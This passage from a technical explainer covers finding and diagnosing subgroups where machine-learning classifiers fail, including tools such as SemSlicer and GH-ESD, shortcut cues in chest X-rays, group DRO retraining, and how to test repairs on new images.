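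This links the words more closely to the network, but the words can come only from the network's list of concepts. The objection also applies to people, whose descriptions are no more connected to the network's calculations than GPT's are.

Who wrote a description matters most when someone uses it to explain why the classifier fails. It doesn't matter for the more modest claim that accuracy is low on images that fit the description, because an analyst can test that claim by counting errors on those images. But testing can't make up for an omission. If the auxiliary model doesn't mention race when it describes faces, its descriptions won't prompt anyone to test accuracy by race.

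### Collecting everything that fits the words

The most direct test is to collect all the examples in the class that fit the description and measure accuracy on them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. The user types a word or phrase, such as "Muslim". The tool turns it into a yes-or-no question, and a language model answers it for every text in the dataset. A larger model can supply a few worked examples to guide the smaller one that does most of the labelling.

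Searching for keywords is much less effective. In one collection of hotel reviews, only 6% of the reviews about the hotel's location contained the word "location". After reading 30% of the reviews about location, the researchers wrote a longer list of words, but it still matched only 65% of them.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups that already had labels, in four collections of texts. A classifier did significantly worse on seven of the groups than on the whole collection. SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven, with one false alarm, even though SemSlicer made many labelling mistakes. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72%.

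A little arithmetic shows why rough groups can be good enough. Suppose a share p of the collected examples really fits the description, and the classifier does as well on the others as it does on ordinary examples. Then

measured gap = p × true gap

where both gaps are relative to ordinary examples. With p = 0.7, a true gap of 20 points shows up as 14. Leaving out some examples that fit does no harm on average, provided the classifier does equally well on the ones left out.

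Extra examples in a slice can cause a false alarm if accuracy on them is unusually low. In a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, accuracy was 71% on the sentences about gay people but 64% on those that SemSlicer collected for that group. SemSlicer may have included sentences about trans people, on which accuracy was 53%.

The researchers estimate that using SemSlicer to label 6,000 texts for one group cost up to $1.70, compared with $432 for paid annotators. Human labels weren't always better. When the researchers checked 40 texts that SemSlicer had apparently included by mistake, they judged that 24 did belong and that the original annotators had missed them.

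Reading a collected group can also help people see that they chose the wrong words. One researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". After reading them, the researcher realised they actually wanted texts about power imbalance, and a new search took seven minutes.

A vision-language model can label the images, or a person can do it by hand if the class is small. Either one needs written rules. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. They also labelled images without knowing whether the network had got them right, because knowing could influence borderline decisions.

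### New images, counterexamples and other readers

A description should be tested on different images from the ones that suggested it. Repantis and colleagues let an auditor use errors to propose a pattern only if those errors come from outside the data used to test it.

To measure a subgroup's accuracy, the analyst needs photographs that the algorithm never sorted. An error-aware slice collects errors, so the subgroup looks too weak inside the slice and too strong outside it. In the beach example, the slice contained all the errors, so the classifier's accuracy on the 134 matching photographs outside it was 100%, instead of the true 90%.

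A quicker check is to look for counterexamples. Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve examples similar to those that support a description, which can strengthen a mistaken belief. They suggest retrieving examples that contradict it, though this is still untested. For "dogs on beaches", these would be beach photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, and in a class with 135 of them, the analyst would soon give up the idea. Counterexamples alone can't show that a description is wrong, because a classifier that is right about only 40% of dogs in snow does badly on them but will still produce many counterexamples.

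Counterexamples can also improve a description. If the classifier recognises winter cropland when the fields are green but not when the soil is bare, the analyst can narrow "cropland in winter" to "bare cropland" and test that.

People rarely agree about what the images in a slice have in common, so it helps to have several people describe the slice independently and then test each description. If one person writes "winter", another "small fields" and a third "bare soil", labelling the class for all three attributes will show which one is most closely related to the model's accuracy. Each extra description adds a comparison that the correction for multiple comparisons has to account for.

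### Confirming members one at a time

Some groups are easier to recognise than to describe. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which an annotator says whether particular examples belong to the group. A small classifier learns from the answers, and the program then asks the annotator about the example the classifier is least certain of. This repeats until the annotator's time runs out, by which point the classifier can sort the remaining examples.

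They tried it on online comments, using existing labels instead of a human annotator and taking feature vectors from the language model Llama 3.1. For comments labeled "disagree", the small classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 of a possible 12,504 labels. Choosing the uncertain examples worked better than choosing at random.

The 85.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the group is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The method also worked better for some groups than for others. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, where each group's comments share a vocabulary. With another type of small classifier, the results for "disagree" and "sad" hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

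An annotator could pick a few images in a cluster that clearly belong together and have the program search the whole class for more. This would bring in images from other slices, including those that the classifier got right. But the annotator needs a consistent idea of what the group is. Two people who would describe a slice differently would probably also judge borderline images differently, and the program would learn a different group from each.

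### Starting from the words

Several recent methods start from descriptions instead of clusters. Researchers at Apple designed the most developed of these, *GH-ESD*, for object detection, where the model has to locate each object in a picture.

The descriptions come from two sources. A language model lists likely difficulties from general knowledge, such as bicycles at night. It also proposes others based on captions of regions in the actual images. A vision-language model then looks at each region and answers whether it fits the description. The method turns the raw scores for the two possible answers, z(yes) and z(no), into a number between 0 and 1:

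fit = exp(z(yes)) / [exp(z(yes)) + exp(z(no))]

The results include only descriptions for which errors rise as images fit the description better. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. Most people would have expected "very distant cars" to pass too, but it was excluded because its errors followed no consistent trend.

The researchers compared their method, GH-ESD, with HiBug2 on a list of weaknesses that three experts had defined. GH-ESD proposed 102 descriptions, of which 74% matched a listed weakness, and together they covered 90% of the list. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and together they covered 71% of the list. Part of the difference is that GH-ESD can describe a relation between two objects, such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person", while HiBug2 lists separate attributes, such as "bicycle" and "partly hidden", which lose the relation.

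These figures probably overstate how well GH-ESD works. The team that developed it also built the benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that wrote GH-ESD's descriptions, also judged which ones matched the experts' list. The trend test keeps the steepest slope from many short stretches of the data, some with as few as five regions, so chance alone can produce a large slope. The researchers also tried a rank-correlation test with a significance threshold, and it did about equally well.

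On image classification, GH-ESD's advantage over clustering depends on the data. GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 1.00 on both Waterbirds and the celebrity faces, while Domino had 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on the faces. On NICO++, which has more varied objects and backgrounds, GH-ESD scored between 0.64 and 0.69 and Domino between 0.24 and 0.27.

Most of the descriptions' accuracy came from general knowledge. In the detection tests, descriptions from general knowledge alone had a precision at 10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the captions alone and 0.73 for those from both. This is encouraging for ordinary photographs, because people have written at length about what makes them difficult. It is less encouraging for images from a new kind of scanner or of a crop that few people have photographed, because a language model has less knowledge to draw on.

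A list of generated descriptions may be incomplete. Clustering can find a group that nobody thought to describe, as it did with the sevens that have a bar through the stem. An analyst can therefore use both clustering and generated descriptions on the same class, then remove from each failing slice the images that a tested description already accounts for. If many errors remain, a person should next compare those images with similar ones that the classifier got right.

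## What can a slice show about the cause of a failure, and what should be done?

Suppose a developer compares the slice with correctly labelled images, arrives at a description such as "bare cropland", and confirms on new images that the classifier does badly on it. The developer still doesn't know why. The training set may contain too few bare fields, or many of them may have the wrong label. The classifier may depend on a cue that bare fields lack. Or bare cropland and dry grassland may look the same in a single image. Any of these causes could produce a slice with 10% accuracy, but they need different remedies.

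### Signs of the four causes

| Cause | Sign in the slice | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | The nearest training images are few and far away | Add or remove such images and retrain | Collect more, or give the existing ones more weight |
| Wrong labels | The classifier confidently contradicts the labels, or near-identical images have different labels | Have someone relabel the images without seeing the old labels | Correct the labels, then retrain if the training labels were wrong |
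| Spurious cue | The images lack something that most of the class has | Add or remove the cue and leave the rest of the image alone | Collect images that break the link between cue and class |
| Overlap with another class | Nearly all the errors go to one class, whose images look the same | Ask whether an expert can tell them apart from the same input | Add more informative inputs, or don't use the classifier there |

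A good first step is to find the 20 closest training images to each test image in the slice, using a separate encoder's latent space. If they are much farther away than for other slices, the classifier probably had too few similar images to learn from. If they are close but mostly labelled as the class that the classifier wrongly predicts, either the two classes overlap or someone mislabelled the training images. If they are close and labelled as the right class, a spurious cue or wrong test labels are more likely causes.

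The rarity of a slice is weak evidence that a shortage of training images caused the model's errors on it. In the hip-fracture data of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, the detector missed a larger share of cervical fractures than of fractures at the rarest location, which had about a third as many images. Changing the training set gives stronger evidence. In the dolphin experiment described earlier, removing three quarters of the dolphins lowered accuracy on dolphins by 14 points, so the shortage must have caused the drop. A developer who can't yet collect more images can train once on half the data and once on all of it. If accuracy rises much more on the slice than elsewhere, more examples will probably help.

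A failure can also have several causes at once. A radiologist who reviewed the bone X-rays from the same study found that the original labels had marked only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Poor labels could explain the detector's low AUC on this disease, but so could its subtle signs. Separating the two effects would require correcting the labels and retraining the detector.

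### Imbalance and inherent hardness

Sohoni and colleagues distinguish failures caused by imbalance, which retraining can correct, from those caused by inherent hardness, which it can't. Imbalance harms performance on a rare subgroup because ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the subgroup contributes little to that average. In their example, two classes each have a common and a rare subgroup, and the members of each subgroup lie close to one point.

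| Class | Subgroup | Position (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | 4x₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Common | (4, 4) | 8 | 12 |
| Positive | Rare | (−4, 2) | −2 | 12 |
| Negative | Common | (−4, −4) | −8 | −12 |
| Negative | Rare | (4, −2) | 2 | −12 |

As the rare subgroups shrink, a linear classifier with a limit on the size of its weights ends up labeling an example positive whenever x₁ + x₂ is above zero. This rule gets both common subgroups right and both rare ones wrong. The rule in the last column gets all four right. The data contain enough information to learn this second rule, and training that counts the rare subgroups more heavily can find it.

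Inherent hardness is the lowest error on the worst subgroup that any classifier of a given type could reach:

hardness = min over f of (max over c of error of f on c)

where f ranges over the classifiers of that type and c over the subgroups. Only a more flexible type of classifier or more informative inputs can lower this number.

Suppose 100 satellite images show dead stems with soil between them, and that 30 are cropland and 70 are grassland, but the two look the same in every band. The most accurate classifier calls them all grassland, getting all 70 grassland images right and all 30 cropland images wrong. So even the best possible classifier can fail on every image in a slice. Retraining could make it answer "cropland" at random half the time, which would raise its accuracy on the cropland to 50% but lower its accuracy on the grassland to 50%. No classifier restricted to these images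 can do better on the worse of the two groups. More images of the same kind wouldn't help, but images of the same places on several dates could.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes a similar distinction by splitting the difference in average loss between two groups into three parts:

difference = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The noise N is the loss that even the best possible classifier would have with the given inputs. The bias B comes from systematic mistakes of the learning method, and the variance V comes from which training examples it happened to receive. Collecting more examples of the worse group can reduce V. If the groups differ in N, closing the gap requires either more information about each case or a model that does worse than necessary on at least one group. A developer should track the accuracy of the worst group as well as the gap, because the gap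 also narrows when the better group gets worse.

### Chest drains and the difference between men and women

Earlier researchers had found that detectors of collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used clustering to look for the reason. They trained detectors on two public collections, CXR14 and CheXpert, with one X-ray per patient. They clustered the X-rays by the detector's feature vectors, treating those with and without a collapsed lung separately. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the detector's confidence that the disease is present and the true label (1 if present, 0 if absent).

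The best and worst slices differed in how many X-rays showed a chest drain. The detector was also more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, in both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. (The paper's text has more drains than average in the worst slice of collapsed lungs. A shortcut would produce the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

The share of patients with a drain differed by sex. In CXR14, 49.5% of men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In CheXpert, the shares were almost equal among patients with a collapsed lung, but among those without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A detector that treats a drain as a sign of disease would miss more women in CXR14 and raise more false alarms for men in CheXpert.

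Olesen and colleagues used CheXpert to test whether a shortcut based on chest drains explains a model's performance gap between men and women. With the natural mix of patients, the AUC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001). When they made drains equally common in men and women, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

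This is fairly good evidence, because the anatomy of men and women was the same in both comparisons and only the mix of patients changed. But a non-significant difference may still be real. Patients with drains may also differ in how ill they are or how the hospital took the X-ray, and balancing the drains partly balances these differences too. The slices also differed in the patients' other diseases, which Olesen and colleagues mention as a possible explanation but didn't explore. Erasing the drain from an X-ray and running the detector again would isolate the drain's effect.

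For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, they noticed the cables of heart monitors in some slices. They labelled 100 X-rays from each of four slices and found cables in these shares:

| X-rays | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The reversal between the two rows is typical of a shortcut, since the detector does badly on healthy patients with the cue and on sick patients without it. The clustering also saved work, because 400 labels were enough to reveal the pattern. However, the researchers didn't repeat the balancing test for cables, so the cables are only a likely cause of the errors. Cables may just be more common in patients whose X-rays look alike for other reasons.

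### A planted cause and an unexplained slice

Bissoto and colleagues (2025) created the cause of failure themselves by adding two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. In training, each mark appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the X-rays with an enlarged heart and on 40%, 30% or 20% of the others. In the test set, the marks were equally common in both classes, so a classifier that had learned to rely on them would make mistakes.

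The researchers then divided the test set into 15 slices with a simplified version of Domino that uses the classifier's predictions but not the true labels. The slices that separated the marks best had accuracies close to those of the four real groups (no mark, tag only, lines only, both). An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed much of the difference in accuracy, because the tag also affected the classifier. The cause of these differences is certain because the researchers controlled how often each mark appeared with the disease. One slice matched none of the four groups, and something in the original X-rays may have produced it. The experiment shows that clustering can find groups that a spurious cue creates, at least when the cue is easy to see.

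The unaltered images gave much weaker evidence about causes. The skin-lesion slice with 5% accuracy contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so the classifier must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. For this collection, Bissoto and colleagues had set γ, the weight on the classifier's predictions, to 50, five times the value in the original Domino study, so the algorithm may have grouped these lesions largely because the classifier gave them the same wrong label. The slices corresponded well to lesion colour and size, but neither explains the failure, so its cause remains unknown.

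### Retraining on clusters

A developer can also try to raise accuracy on the weak slices without knowing the cause. The usual method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

where θ stands for the network's parameters and L(g, θ) is the average loss on group g. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to one group and 5% to another. A network with losses of 0.2 and 1.2 on the two groups has an average of 0.25. A network with losses of 0.3 and 0.4 has an average of about 0.31. Ordinary training prefers the first network and group DRO prefers the second. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it whenever that group's loss is high.

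GEORGE uses the clusters it finds in the training images as the groups. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that doesn't use clustering. It trains a network, then divides each class into the examples the network got right and those it got wrong. Each part gets its own output, "easy" or "hard", and training continues with these as the new labels. The method can repeat the split, and at the end it merges the outputs back into the original classes.

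The table compares accuracy on the worst-performing labelled subgroup after each kind of training. For skin lesions, it gives the AUC on benign lesions without a coloured patch.

| Training | Waterbirds | Faces | Digits | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.922 |
| Group DRO on GEORGE's clusters | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 0.912 |
| Easy and hard outputs | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 0.924 |
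| Group DRO on the true subgroups | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 0.923 |

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy by about 13 points on both Waterbirds and the faces, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on the faces. On the faces, the clusters may have contributed little to the gain. Sohoni and colleagues note in an appendix that GEORGE did poorly there even compared with group DRO on whole classes or on random groups. Clustering BiT's vectors instead raised worst-group accuracy on the faces to 87.3%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.5%. On Waterbirds, the result also depended on the validation images they used to choose which version of the network to keep. When they gave rare birds more weight in that choice, worst-group accuracy reached 83.3%.

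No method made a clear difference on the skin lesions, and GEORGE lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927. Even with the true subgroup labels, group DRO didn't significantly reduce the training loss on the lesions without a patch, although training loss is normally the easiest to reduce. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are inherently harder to classify, perhaps for a network of that size. It is therefore useful to check whether retraining aimed directly at a slice can lower its training loss. If it can't, giving the slice more weight won't solve the problem.

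Garg and colleagues got their large gains on two collections with a strong spurious cue, where the network's mistakes indicate the subgroups well. They calculate that if the background matches the bird 95% of the time and the network's prediction matches the background 98% of the time, birds on mismatched backgrounds account for 72% of the errors. In the experiment, the method assigned 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men to the "hard" outputs, but only 47% of the benign lesions without a patch. On the digits, where the weakness came from a rare digit, the method did no better than ordinary training.

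### Results on medical images

Studies from 2026 report smaller and less consistent gains on medical images. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin photographs and mammograms by appearance and used the clusters as groups in six existing training methods. They compared this with training on recorded groups such as sex and age. With the best method, using clusters raised the average AUC of the worst recorded group from 0.851 to 0.869 and shrank the average gap between groups from 0.082 to 0.067. The gap also shrank with four of the other methods but grew from 0.095 to 0.106 with the sixth.

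Masroor and colleagues prove that no recorded group can have a higher average loss than the worst cluster if each recorded group consists of whole clusters. Their data didn't meet that condition. For example, if a cluster of 100 images has 10 errors, all 10 could belong to the 20 older patients in it, whose error rate would then be 50% rather than the cluster's 10%. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the improvement they found in their experiments.

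*Beyond Metadata* forms groups from properties that a program predicts from each image, such as the patient's age band or the image quality. Adding these groups to five retraining methods on three collections raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons, by 1.2 to 18.4 points. In the other comparison, on chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.2 points and balanced accuracy, the average over the classes, fell from 89.5% to 81.0%.

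Bissoto and colleagues (2026) noticed pacemakers in one of the weakest slices of chest X-rays and retrained the classifier with that slice as a group. Balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain reflects a handful of images and could easily be chance. They call the experiment a proof of concept and say their analysis doesn't establish what caused the performance gaps.

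### Other responses

Collecting more images is the most direct remedy for a shortage of training images, but it can fail when the problem is a spurious cue. If most new X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain, the detector can keep relying on the drain. The developer needs X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains and, just as much, X-rays showing drains in patients whose lungs have not collapsed.

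Splitting the class means training with separate labels, such as "green cropland" and "bare cropland", and merging them afterwards. This helps when the two kinds look very different, because each output has to recognise only one of them. It requires subgroup labels for the training images, or a substitute such as Garg and colleagues' split by errors. It doesn't add examples of a rare kind, and it can't separate bare cropland from grassland that looks the same.

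Setting a separate decision threshold for each slice requires no retraining. Sohoni and colleagues recommend it for the skin lesions, because a threshold chosen from the overall results would give a lower sensitivity than intended on the harder cases. The AUC within a slice indicates whether this can work. In the slice with many heavy men, where the heart classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts, the AUC was 0.77. This means the classifier usually gave diseased X-rays higher scores than healthy ones, so a lower threshold would find more of the enlarged hearts but also produce more false alarms. If the AUC were near 0.5, changing the threshold would not help much.

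Thresholds are hard to apply to slices within a single class, because the true class of a new image is unknown. The program has to assign the image to a slice by its feature vector alone, so a threshold that recovers more bare cropland will also apply to grassland with similar feature vectors. Its effect has to be measured on both classes.

The developer can also decline to use the classifier on some images. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in a failing slice to a specialist, even if no one can explain the failure. Selecting patients by the slice itself is safer than selecting them by its description. The classifier missed enlarged hearts no more often in men or in the most obese patients than in the whole test set, so a rule based on either trait would be a poor way to find the missed cases. The doctor could also order a better image. For example, a front-to-back X-ray makes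 the heart look larger than a back-to-front one, so the doctor could order a back-to-front X-ray when the front-to-back one is ambiguous.

### Testing a repair on new images

The images used to find a weak slice are a poor test of the repair, because the slice stood out partly through bad luck. Suppose a slice has 50 images. Any retrained version of the classifier would get 20 of them right and 20 wrong, and would have an even chance on each of the other 10. The original version happened to miss 8 of those 10, so its accuracy was 44%. Retraining with only a new random seed would give an expected accuracy of 50%, and the 6-point gain would look like a successful repair.

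Reusing the same images makes the score on the slice even less reliable as a measure of improvement. A developer who tries ten remedies and keeps the one that scores best on the slice has fitted that choice to those images. Training on images that closely resemble them, such as patches next to the failing ones in the same satellite scene, also raises the score without showing that the classifier can recognise bare cropland elsewhere.

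The developer should test the remedy on new images from other patients or places. These images should be assigned to slices with the original encoder and cluster centres, because retraining changes the classifier's feature vectors and could change which images belong to the slice. The developer should compare the result with that of a classifier retrained with a new seed but no remedy. The test also has to include the other slices and classes, because a classifier that has only become more likely to answer "cropland" will do better on bare fields and worse on dry meadows.
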